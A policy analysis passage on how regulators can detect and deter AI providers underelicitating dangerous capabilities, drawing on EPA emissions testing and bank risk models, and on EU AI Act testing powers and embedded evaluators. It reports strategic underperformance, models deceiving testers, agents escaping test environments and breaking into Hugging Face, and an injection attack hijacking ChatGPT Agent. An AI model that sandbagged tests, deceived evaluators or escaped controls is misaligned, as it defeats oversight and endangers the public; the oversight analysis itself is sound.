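| 5% | 19B |
| 10% | 9B |
| 20% | 4B |
| 50% | B |
| 80% | 0.25B |

The probability of detection, q, is the chance that the regulator tests the model multiplied by the chance that the test exposes the gap. Suppose the regulator tests one model in four, and a provider has underelicited its model by 10 points. A test with 50 tasks has a 17% chance of exposing the gap, so q is 0.25 × 0.17, or about 4%, and the penalty must exceed 22B. With 500 tasks, q rises to about 22%, and a penalty of 3.5B is enough.

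Delay makes deterrence harder. If the provider enjoys a fraction d of the benefit before the regulator corrects the score, underelicitation pays when

(1 − q)B + qdB > qF

Suppose the thresholds rise so fast that the model would have left the regulated class after a year anyway, and the regulator takes six months to replace the score. The provider then keeps half of B even if detection is certain, so without a penalty it still gains from underelicitation.

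Weak testing also costs less than good testing. If it saves a provider 0.1B and q is 20%, the smallest penalty that deters it rises from 4B to 4.5B. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) includes the cost of preparing a report in a similar calculation for an AI agent that may mislead an auditor.

A regulator can't simply set an enormous penalty, because honest providers sometimes look guilty by chance. If the regulator tests one model in four with a 2.5% false alarm rate, an honest provider has a 0.6% chance of being penalised. With a penalty of 22B, its expected cost is about 0.14B. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) treat it as a basic requirement that a good system makes the market unprofitable for providers that break the rules but leaves it profitable for those that comply.

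A regulator could protect honest providers by treating the score and the penalty separately. It could replace a provider's score whenever its own is reliably higher, whatever the reason for the difference. It would impose a penalty only if it could show that the provider made a false declaration, withheld a better result or neglected a duty to test properly. Without that duty, a provider could choose a weak method, declare it honestly and risk nothing worse than having its score replaced.

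Singh and colleagues also prove that no penalty can make some rules work perfectly if the regulator sees only a system's outputs. Suppose a system must score below 50% on both a biology test and a hacking test. One model scores 60% and 30%, and another scores 30% and 60%, so each breaks the rule. A provider that sends each request to one of them at random gets about 45% on both tests and appears to comply. A regulator that sets its limits low enough to catch this mixture will also catch any single model that complies with the rule by scoring 45% on both. The regulator could avoid this problem by finding out which models make up the system, but it would need access to more than the outputs.

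### Objections to the rule

#### The regulator may be worse at testing

Providers know their own models and usually have more staff and computing power than a regulator. Gringras and Salahshoor suspect that outside researchers may systematically understate what models can do. Even researchers who disclose every setting may have used poor prompts.

The one-way rule limits the harm from a weak test by the regulator, because such a test never lowers a score. But a weak test is less likely to detect underelicitation, so the penalty has to be higher. People may also treat the regulator's failure to find a higher score as confirmation of the provider's score. The regulator should publish how much effort it put into testing, as it expects the provider to do.

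Repeating a declared method takes less skill than inventing a better one, so a regulator with few experts could start there.

#### Stronger testing may be unrealistic

A provider may object, sometimes rightly, that no real user would spend a month building a scaffold or make 50 attempts at a task. One of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of the coding problems on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. If the threshold were 50%, the model's classification would depend on whether five attempts are realistic.

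The regulator should therefore decide which procedures count as feasible before it starts testing. If the legal standard is success on a single attempt, a best-of-five score shouldn't replace the provider's result. But a provider can hardly call a method unrealistic if the method relies on features it sells to customers. OpenAI, for example, sells the features that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC Prize's games.

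The regulator could also report the least demanding procedure that takes the model over the threshold. A result is harder to dismiss as unrealistic if it took an ordinary scaffold and a day's work to produce.

#### Rivals may be tested unequally

If the regulator spends a month on one company's model and a day on another's, the first company may face heavier duties even if the models are equally capable. This objection is strongest when the threshold depends on a reference model, as in the proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues. Suppose the reference model scores 50% under the common procedure, and a better scaffold raises a new model from 45% to 60%. If the same scaffold would raise the reference model to 65%, the new model still scores lower.

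The regulator should then run the reference model in the better scaffold too, and use that score as the threshold. It doesn't need to do this when the threshold marks a fixed level of danger. A model that can help someone carry out a serious attack is just as dangerous whether or not a rival model was properly tested, although the regulator should test the rival as well.

Common tests are becoming easier to organise. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that provides common data, metrics and scoring and hides the test questions from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Such a programme treats companies equally, but it can still underelicit some models more than others. If a regulator also tests some models harder, it could choose them by a published rule, for example every model within 10 points of the threshold and a random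 sample of the rest.

#### The provider needs a right to contest

The regulator can also be wrong. Its scaffold may contain the solution, its grader may accept bad answers, or it may have tested a different version of the model. A lucky run may have pushed the score above the threshold. Because the rule lets a single higher result override the provider's, one such error could impose duties on the provider that the model's capabilities don't justify.

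A provider can check for these errors only if it sees the regulator's procedure, the records of the runs and the result on each task. If the test used hidden questions, an independent expert could examine them instead of the provider, so that the provider doesn't learn the answers. The provider could also ask the regulator to repeat the procedure that produced the higher result on new tasks.

Another low score from the provider shouldn't be enough to win a challenge, since it doesn't contradict the regulator's higher score. The provider has to show that the higher score is invalid, due to chance, or based on a method that isn't feasible.

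The regulator also has to decide whether the duties apply while the challenge is under way. If they are suspended, a provider can gain months by contesting a result it knows to be sound, but if they apply at once, an honest provider may pay for protections it didn't need. A short deadline for resolving the challenge reduces both risks, and repeating a test on new tasks should take days or weeks. The regulator could also apply the cheaper duties immediately, such as reporting serious incidents, and delay the expensive ones until the repeat test is finished.

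## How vehicle and bank regulators replace a firm's own measurements

Car makers in the United States measure their own exhaust emissions, and large banks in many countries estimate the risk of their own loans. Both save money when their figures are low, as an AI provider does when its model scores just under a threshold. Their regulators have had decades to work out when to replace a firm's figure with another.

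### Whose emissions data become official

An American car maker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a new model. To get one, it tests a car itself and sends the agency the results. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) describes how the car runs on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds and instruments analyse the exhaust. Regulations prescribe five of these patterns, called test cycles, for city driving, highways, hard acceleration, hot weather and cold weather. The basic city cycle lasts 1,874 seconds.

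The EPA repeats some of these tests in its own laboratory, a practice it calls confirmatory testing. According to TransportPolicy.net's *US: Compliance and Enforcement*, in the late 2000s it checked about 15% of the groups of similar vehicles that makers submitted. It picked two thirds of these at random, and most of the rest because they used new technology or came close to the limit.

Under part 86 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, the result of a valid EPA confirmatory test replaces the maker's original result as the official one. If nobody runs a confirmatory test, the maker's figure stands.

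The EPA's test result replaces the manufacturer's whether it is higher or lower, whereas the precedence rule for AI can only raise a score. Both laboratories run the same driving cycle and measure the same gas, so either result could be too high or too low.

A maker whose car fails can ask for a retest, and the second result becomes official. This protects honest makers from bad luck, because a car with a 2.5% chance of failing one test has only a 0.06% chance of failing two, if the errors are independent. The retest rule is also lenient, because a car with a 50% chance of failing each test has a 75% chance of passing at least one of the two.

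Under a parallel rule on fuel economy, the eCFR's *Review of fuel economy and CO2 emission data, testing by the Administrator*, a maker that runs the confirmatory test itself must test again or accept the lower figure if the result differs from the original by 3% or more. A maker that measured 40 miles per gallon and then 38 can avoid a third test by accepting 38. When the EPA runs the test, its officials judge whether the results disagree. If they do, the officials repeat the test until two results match, and reject the car if no two match after four tests.

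Under the emissions rules, if the EPA finds that a carmaker's equipment or procedures give different results from the EPA's own, it accepts no test data from that carmaker until the carmaker has found the cause and shown that its data are valid. One discrepancy can therefore delay a whole range of cars, and the EPA doesn't have to prove intent. An AI regulator that found a large unexplained elicitation gap could likewise refuse all the provider's scores until the provider explained it.

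The EPA can also let sales begin before it finishes testing. It gives the maker a conditional certificate, and the maker must stop sales immediately and repair the cars at its own expense if they turn out to exceed the limits. A similar arrangement might work while an AI provider contests a regulator's result, although nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

### The Volkswagen case

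Confirmatory testing did not catch Volkswagen. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on highways, city streets and mountain roads in California. They called the cars Vehicles A, B and C, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst as Volkswagens. The limit for nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air, was about 0.043 grams per kilometre:

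| Car | Laboratory result on the city cycle | Road result, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 |
| Vehicle B | 0.016 g/km, under 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 |
| Vehicle C | Not tested | 1 or less, but about 10 on mountain roads |

Vehicle A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. If anything, the road tests should have produced lower emissions, because the engines were already warm and a cold start usually raises emissions.

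The road tests couldn't show why the results differed so much. Thompson and colleagues suggested a technical reason for part of Vehicle A's excess emissions and warned against generalising from three cars. Vehicle B stayed under the limit when cruising on flat roads, and the car that wasn't a Volkswagen also had high emissions on hills.

In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected when a car was being tested. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and switched off important parts the rest of the time, so some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. By January 2017 the Justice Department's case had led to $4.3 billion in civil and criminal penalties and the indictment of six executives and employees.

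Repeating the official test could not expose this software, because the EPA drove the same cycles as Volkswagen. The EPA also tested customers' cars, but with the same laboratory procedures. It told its inspector general that it had also missed the fraud because diesel cars were too small a part of the market to get much attention, and because Volkswagen had broken the rules by not declaring the software. In the laboratory, the cars were comfortably below the limit. A regulator that retests only models near a threshold would miss a firm that had cheated by a wide margin, which is a good reason to pick some models at random.

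Outside experts told the EPA Office of Inspector General that people had expected damage to a firm's reputation and heavy American penalties to deter fraud. But the chance of detection in the EPA's laboratory was close to zero. Roadside sensors in Colorado had recorded the Volkswagens' unusual emissions before the university's study, though people noticed this only when they went back to the data afterwards.

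In the terms used for AI models, Volkswagen's software was strategic underperformance, because the company had changed the product. The EPA has also dealt with something closer to underelicitation. In a realistic test, the rollers resist the wheels as much as a real road and the air would. If a maker understates that force, an unaltered car does less work and its measured emissions fall. EPA audits of this setting led to a $100 million penalty. If the EPA had only repeated a test with the maker's understated figure, it would have got the same misleading result, just as a regulator would if it reran an AI provider's weak harness.

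### Tests the maker cannot predict

A week after the accusation against Volkswagen, Bunker (2015) warned manufacturers in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* that the EPA might test any car under any conditions the car could reasonably meet in normal use. The agency now alters the standard test cycles, creates new ones and measures emissions on the road. In January 2017, it accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal device in diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks. The EPA's inspector general advised the agency to tell manufacturers in general terms what to expect, but to keep the specific tests secret.

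European regulators had begun preparing road tests before the scandal. ICCT (2014), the research group that commissioned the American study, mentions a European Commission working group on adding road tests to the approval of new cars. New models have had to pass one since September 2017. The road limit for nitrogen oxides was at first 2.1 times the laboratory limit, partly because road measurements are less exact.

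Another EU law, which has applied since September 2020, covers vehicles already on the market. National authorities must check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered in their country the year before. The Commission can test vehicles itself, order recalls and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

### How a bank's own model sets its capital

A bank must fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that losses fall on the owners before they reach depositors. Riskier loans require more capital. Under the first international rules, Basel I, regulators sorted loans into broad categories and gave each a fixed risk weight. Plosser and Santos explain in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* that Basel II let banks use their own models instead. For each loan, the bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default, the amount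 the borrower would owe at default, and the share of that amount the bank would lose. A regulatory formula turns these estimates into a risk weight.

A bank has lent €100 million to a large company, due in two and a half years, and would lose 45% of the loan in a default. If the bank estimates a 1% annual chance of default, the Basel formula gives a risk weight of 92%. With a basic requirement of 8%, the bank needs 0.08 × 0.92 × €100 million, or about €7.4 million, of capital. If it estimates 0.5% instead, the risk weight falls to 70% and the required capital to about €5.6 million. Halving the estimate cuts the required capital by €1.8 million without making the loan any safer.

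### Evidence that banks understate risk

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German banks, which could start using their own risk models in 2007. The banks switched in stages, and the researchers had data on individual loans. In the working-paper version, they report that the banks' estimated default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. Banks that gained more from understating risk understated it more, which is hard to explain as honest error. Some of the gap may still have been honest error, since the financial crisis began soon after the reform.

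Regulators can also look for bias without waiting for borrowers to default. In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to the same borrower, so each has to estimate the same borrower's probability of default. *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that within American syndicates, banks with less capital reported lower risk, even after allowing for lasting differences between banks, such as one always being more optimistic. The pattern was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. Low-capital banks' estimates also matched loan prices less well, which suggests that they contained less information about the risk. An earlier version of the paper found that the gap in estimated default probability could reach one percentage point across a whole portfolio.

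Disagreement between banks is weak evidence of bias without a pattern like this. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large American banks' estimates for the same loans and found that they differed widely, but that only a few banks were consistently high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, link such differences to the banks' models and private information as well as their incentives.

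An AI regulator could look for the same kind of pattern by measuring the gap between its own scores and the provider's, both on benchmarks the provider advertises and on benchmarks that trigger legal duties. If the provider's scores are close to the regulator's on the first group but consistently well below them on the second, incompetence is a less likely explanation.

### The output floor

Bank regulators have also limited how much a bank can gain from its own model. The Basel Committee, which sets the international standards, agreed in December 2017 on an "output floor". A bank multiplies each loan by its risk weight and adds up the results, once with weights from its own models and once with the regulators' standard weights. It must then base its capital on

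max(own total, 72.5% of the standard total)

Suppose a bank held only loans like the one to the large company, worth €100 million in all, with a standard weight of 100%. Honest estimates would give a total of €92 million and the halved ones €70 million, while the floor would be €72.5 million. The bank would need €5.8 million of capital rather than €5.6 million, still €1.6 million less than with honest estimates. The floor leaves the bank most of what it gained, but the bank gains nothing more by lowering its estimates further. Supervisors don't have to find out whether the bank was biased. The drawback is that a bank whose loans really are that safe also has to hold the extra capital.

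Countries have adopted the floor slowly and unevenly. The EU started at 50% in January 2025 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, with some exceptions lasting longer. The UK plans to start in January 2027, and Canada halted its increases at 67.5% in 2025. American regulators proposed a version in 2023 and then set out to revise it. An older American law already prevents large banks from using their own models to hold less capital than the standard requirement.

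### Applying these methods to AI models

The Volkswagen case supports letting an AI regulator use any feasible test method, not only the one the provider declared. If the EPA had been limited to the carmaker's own test cycles, it would have kept confirming false results. An AI regulator could change the test conditions by using a different scaffold, rewording the tasks or testing with the settings that paying customers use.

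An output floor for AI would need an estimate that doesn't depend on the provider's tests, and training compute is the obvious basis for one. In the earlier example, a model's training compute predicted a combined score of about 1.5, but its provider reported 0.2. The regulator could let the provider's tests lower the expected score by at most 0.5. The model would then count as 1.0, just above the example threshold of 0.99, until the regulator tested it. A percentage floor wouldn't make sense on this scale, because a score of zero only means that a model is average.

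Such a floor would limit the reward for weak testing, but it would be unfair to a provider that had used a lot of compute on a poor model. The regulator could reduce the unfairness by testing such models first.

Car regulation also gives some support to penalties that go beyond correcting the figure. In the 1970s the EPA found that some production cars broke the limits although the prototypes had passed, so it began ordering unannounced tests of cars straight off the assembly line. A failure could stop sales. According to *US: Compliance and Enforcement*, makers were soon testing 100 times as many cars as the EPA audited, and by the mid-1980s failures were rare. Better engineering may explain part of the improvement, but a few unannounced checks with serious consequences seem to have made companies test much more on their own.

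### Where the comparison breaks down

The EPA can publish a test cycle and use it for years. It started with one in 1972 and has since added four. Manufacturers learn to optimise for the cycles, and the gap between laboratory and road emissions has widened, but a gram of nitrogen oxide is the same quantity in both places. The best procedure for testing an AI model may change within months, as it did when DeepSeek updated R1, so a fixed test can become too weak even if no provider tries to exploit it.

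Regulators of cars and banks can also find out later whether a firm's figure was wrong. Anyone with portable instruments can measure a car's exhaust on the road, and borrowers eventually repay or default. An AI model's full capability may never become apparent in use, so a year without surprises doesn't show that the provider's score was right.

Bank supervisors also have far more data than an AI regulator would. Behn and colleagues could look for bias across a large number of loans, while an AI provider may release only a few models a year. By the time a regulator had enough results to recognise a pattern of weak testing, most of the models would probably be out of date.

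## Legal powers and access for regulator-run testing

The European Commission can now test general-purpose AI models itself and demand extensive access to them, but no EU rule determines whose score counts when the Commission's differs from the developer's. In American car regulation, by contrast, a written rule replaces the manufacturer's test result with the EPA's.

### When the Commission can test a model

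*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act gives the AI Office two grounds for testing a model. In both cases, the office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The compliance ground lets the AI Office check whether a provider is meeting its obligations under the Act, but only if the information it has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. According to the copy of the law on SpringLex (2024), the AI Office can use that article to request the documentation that the Act requires, or anything else it needs to assess compliance.

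The systemic-risk ground lets the AI Office investigate EU-wide risks from models in the systemic-risk class, particularly after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete EU-wide risk or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider on its behalf.

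Before demanding access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing. This is a good time to get the provider to describe its elicitation in detail, because the provider doesn't yet know what the Office will find.

### Reaching a model that tested its way out of the class

The systemic-risk ground covers only models classified as having systemic risk. If a provider has kept its model out of that class with a weak test, the low score also makes it harder for the regulator to check the model. This matters most for models below the training-compute threshold, since those above it are in the class by default.

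The Commission could reply that a model belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities, whether or not its provider has reported them. On that reading, the systemic-risk ground applied all along. But the Commission would need evidence of those capabilities before it could test for them, and testing is the best way to get that evidence.

The compliance ground looks more useful. A provider breaks the Act if its model has high-impact capabilities and it doesn't notify the Commission, so the AI Office can't assess compliance without knowing what the model can do. The Office would first ask how the provider tested the model. If the provider reported only a score of 60% from one plain harness, the Office could reasonably call that information insufficient and run its own test. This reading seems sound but is untested.

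Article 53 requires providers outside the class to document their testing process and results, so they should have records to hand over. The Act exempts free and open-source models outside the class from this requirement, but a regulator can download those models and test them without anyone's permission.

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert, using criteria such as training compute and the number of users. The AI Office can then test the model on the systemic-risk ground. But the Commission has to classify the model before measuring it, so it would need other evidence to justify the decision, such as a university's higher score or a suspicious gap between two closely related models.

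The Commission can therefore still get access to a model after a weak test, but the process takes longer. An information request, a reply, a consultation with the Board and a formal request for access could easily take months, and the provider keeps its lighter duties in the meantime.

### What access the provider must give

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for these tests. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. When the Commission requests access, it must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it can extend to everything the provider's own employees can use.

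The forms of access that the regulation lists cover most of the elicitation techniques an evaluator might want:

| What the evaluator wants to do | What this requires | Access listed in the regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Improve prompts and scaffolds, or allow more attempts | A fast interface with high limits | Programming interface, with minimum speed and capacity |
| Test without refusals | A helpful-only version, or permission to train one | Internal access, including anything employees have |
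| Fine-tune on demonstrations | A fine-tuning service or the weights | Model weights |
| Add noise to the weights | The weights, or staff who will add the noise | Model weights |
| Find out whether a harness discards reasoning | A view of what the model receives at each step | Source code, and access to inspect and change the system's state |

The clause on speed and capacity matters because a provider could grant every kind of access on the list and still prevent a thorough test by serving the model slowly. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt in its simulated network attacks, so 50 attempts that used the full allowance would process 5 billion tokens. That would take about six days at 10,000 tokens a second, but nearly four months at 500.

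A more general clause requires providers to ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation. This seems to rule out a low token limit or an interface that drops the model's reasoning. It probably also rules out refusals, if the aim is to measure what the model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards.

It is less clear whether a provider has to make something new, such as a version of the model that never refuses. The regulation requires access to the model but doesn't mention training such a version. If the provider doesn't have one, the Commission could ask for the weights and train it, but would need hardware that can run the model. Access to the provider's hosting infrastructure, which is also on the list, might solve that problem.

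The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This would let a regulator use hidden questions without revealing them to the provider.

To learn why a provider chose a weak procedure, a regulator needs internal messages, test logs or accounts from people who were there. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation mentions interviews with employees. The AI Office can request documents under Article 91 and has set up a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

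#### Who runs the test

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call or from a standing list, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. To judge their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources; earlier appointments by the Commission; and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and maintain security protocols. The provider can object to an expert but cannot choose one.

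The rule on contracts could exclude some of the best candidates, because people learn to elicit capability from the most advanced models largely by working with the companies that make them. The regulation tells the Commission to consider contracts but doesn't make them an automatic bar, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence to give up for more skilled candidates.

### Whose result prevails

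The implementing regulation has no clause on whose result prevails when two scores differ. It doesn't define a substantial difference, require a repeat test, or give the Commission's score special legal status. Hobbhahn and colleagues' precedence rule therefore remains a proposal.

The Commission can still cite a higher score as evidence when it rejects a provider's claim that a model has no high-impact capabilities, designates a model, or finds that a provider has broken the Act. It has to give reasons for each of these decisions, and the provider can challenge them in court. The EPA only has to show that its test was valid, but the Commission would also have to explain why its procedure measured the model fairly, which could lead to a long dispute about scaffolds.

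Nothing in the regulation limits the Commission to the method the provider declared, so it can use any procedure that suits the purpose of the evaluation. A precedence clause copied word for word from the 2025 study would narrow its options.

If the Commission plans to fine a provider, it sends preliminary findings, and the provider has a formal right to reply. The provider has at least 21 days to respond in up to 50 pages, plus annexes for evidence. Three weeks is enough time to rerun most benchmarks, but perhaps not to rebuild an unfamiliar scaffold and examine hundreds of long runs.

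The provider also receives the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts may see unredacted documents if they accept the Commission's terms and don't pass the contents on. These experts could check hidden test questions and records of test runs for errors without revealing the answers to the provider. But this access is part of proceedings that can end in a fine. A provider that only wants to dispute the score has no equivalent procedure in the regulation, and no right to a retest like the one American car makers have.

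In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. A high score on a capability test therefore wouldn't be enough without a breach.

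### The duty to elicit and the fines behind it

Appendix 3.2 of the Code of Practice contains its most specific rule on elicitation. Signatories must meet the state-of-the-art standard and minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers. Suitable techniques include changing the test-time budget and rate limits, improving the scaffold and tools, rewriting prompts, and fine-tuning. Elicitation must also match how customers will use the model, so if a provider sells an agent with a web browser and a long memory, a test without either would be hard to defend.

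The provider still chooses the procedure. The AI Office sees it in the provider's report and can object that it falls short of the state of the art, but the Code doesn't say that the Office's own result then replaces the provider's. Companies that haven't signed the Code have to show compliance in some other way.

The elicitation duty has the same gap as the systemic-risk ground, because it applies only to models in the systemic-risk class. Someone who tests a model to find out whether it belongs in that class has no equally clear duty to test it well. The Commission could close much of this gap by stating that it will treat a score as evidence of low capability only if the test met the standard in Appendix 3.2.

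Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act, giving incorrect or misleading information in answer to a formal request, or refusing access to a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has to show intent or negligence. Because negligence is enough, it is easier to act against motivated neglect, where nobody planned the low score.

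The ceiling limits how much these fines can deter. With a 10% chance of detection, a penalty deters underelicitation only if it is at least nine times what the provider gains. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest fine is €600 million, which deters gains of up to about €67 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, the largest fine is €15 million, which deters gains of up to about €1.7 million. A few months without outside evaluators or new security measures could well be worth more than that to either company. The power to keep a model off the market may deter more, because losing access to the European market would cost a provider far more than the fine.

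The implementing regulation gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, and the period restarts each time it requests information or access, up to a limit of ten years. This partly addresses the problem of delay, because a provider that underelicits a model in 2026 can still face a fine long after the model has become obsolete.

### The first requests for information

The Commission started using its new powers in August. Mätzler dates the first requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another concerned copyright and training data. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the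 safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms. The Act covers them because it applies to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Virkkunen also said the Commission had sent the companies guidance on conducting external evaluations, because the models have become harder to assess and testers need expertise and enough time. If that guidance covers elicitation, a company that disregarded it would find it harder to claim ignorance later.

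A regulator can't use an information request to uncover an ability that the provider has never looked for. In early November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments. In one of them, in July, more than 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had filed reports but the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

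The Commission was still analysing the answers to its first requests at that point. Virkkunen said such requests are always the first step and that formal investigations could follow. None of these accounts mentions an evaluation under Article 92, so it is too early to judge how the access rules work in practice.

Staffing may limit how often the Commission tests models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. If the Office can examine only a few models a year, it is unlikely to detect a weak test, however much access it has.

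### Voluntary testing by the British and American governments

Britain and the United States have tested models for longer than the EU, through voluntary agreements with companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's arrangements with the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. By then, CAISI had spent more than a year evaluating OpenAI's models for abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

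A government tester's own result can change a lot with more effort. In July 2025, CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. It found two, but OpenAI's protections seemed to make them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, CAISI combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent through text it reads. This attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

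If CAISI had stopped after its first analysis, it would have reported no practical way to attack the product. OpenAI had also released the product without finding this attack, or at least without blocking it. The test measured the product's security, not a model's capability, and the account comes from OpenAI, which presents the episode as a success for cooperation. Still, it is a clear case of outside testers finding much more than their first attempt suggested.

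In these arrangements, the government's experts can design their own attacks and tests, but the company decides whether to take part and what access to give. The company sees the findings and can fix any problems they reveal. The published account describes no legal threshold that a government result would trigger. This may make cooperation easier, since the company gets useful security work and no new duties. A company that expected a high score to cost it money might be less forthcoming.

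Britain's AISI also lists events that should prompt new testing, such as a longer context window, a new tool, a service that lets customers fine-tune the model, or an outside discovery that makes a model more capable. The same list would suit the EU. It gives a regulator a reason to test again even if the provider's original test was good, because more procedures have since become feasible.

American states can act through the courts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit may bring internal test records to light, but it usually follows an incident and doesn't replace a capability score.

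### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. These evaluators could learn things that API access alone can't reveal, such as that a team had a better scaffold and didn't use it.

A few days later, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators have no other significant business with AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also called for the involvement of several organisations with different expertise, openness about methods and access, and protection from retaliation. Evaluators would have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with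 employees. Under the conditions, companies could redact a report only temporarily, and only to protect interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security.

Publication became the main dispute. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The issue is difficult because the details of a good elicitation method can be both a trade secret and the evidence that a test was thorough.

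#### Anthropic

Ten days later, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture are off limits. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

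| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier. Anthropic can't veto its findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

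SecureBio, the specialist reviewer for biological weapons, has narrower access than METR and needs permission to publish. For detecting underelicitation, this looks backwards, because a low score on biological weapons is among the most useful to a developer. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review, and METR's wider access may also let it look at the same tests.

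#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, is the first author of the European study that proposed the precedence rule.

Most of this work concerns how models behave and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch bad behaviour, not how capable the models are. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether strong tests can get a model to work against its developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Both reviews involve judging whether a test was good enough, so they could expose weak elicitation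 of harmful behaviour, but neither is set up to check whether a score on a weapons or hacking test is too low.

The terms would also make it hard to publish evidence of motive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's account that it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a manager had rejected a scaffold because it raised a score. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and no document supported it, Apollo couldn't publish the claim, but it could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. OpenAI may also request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

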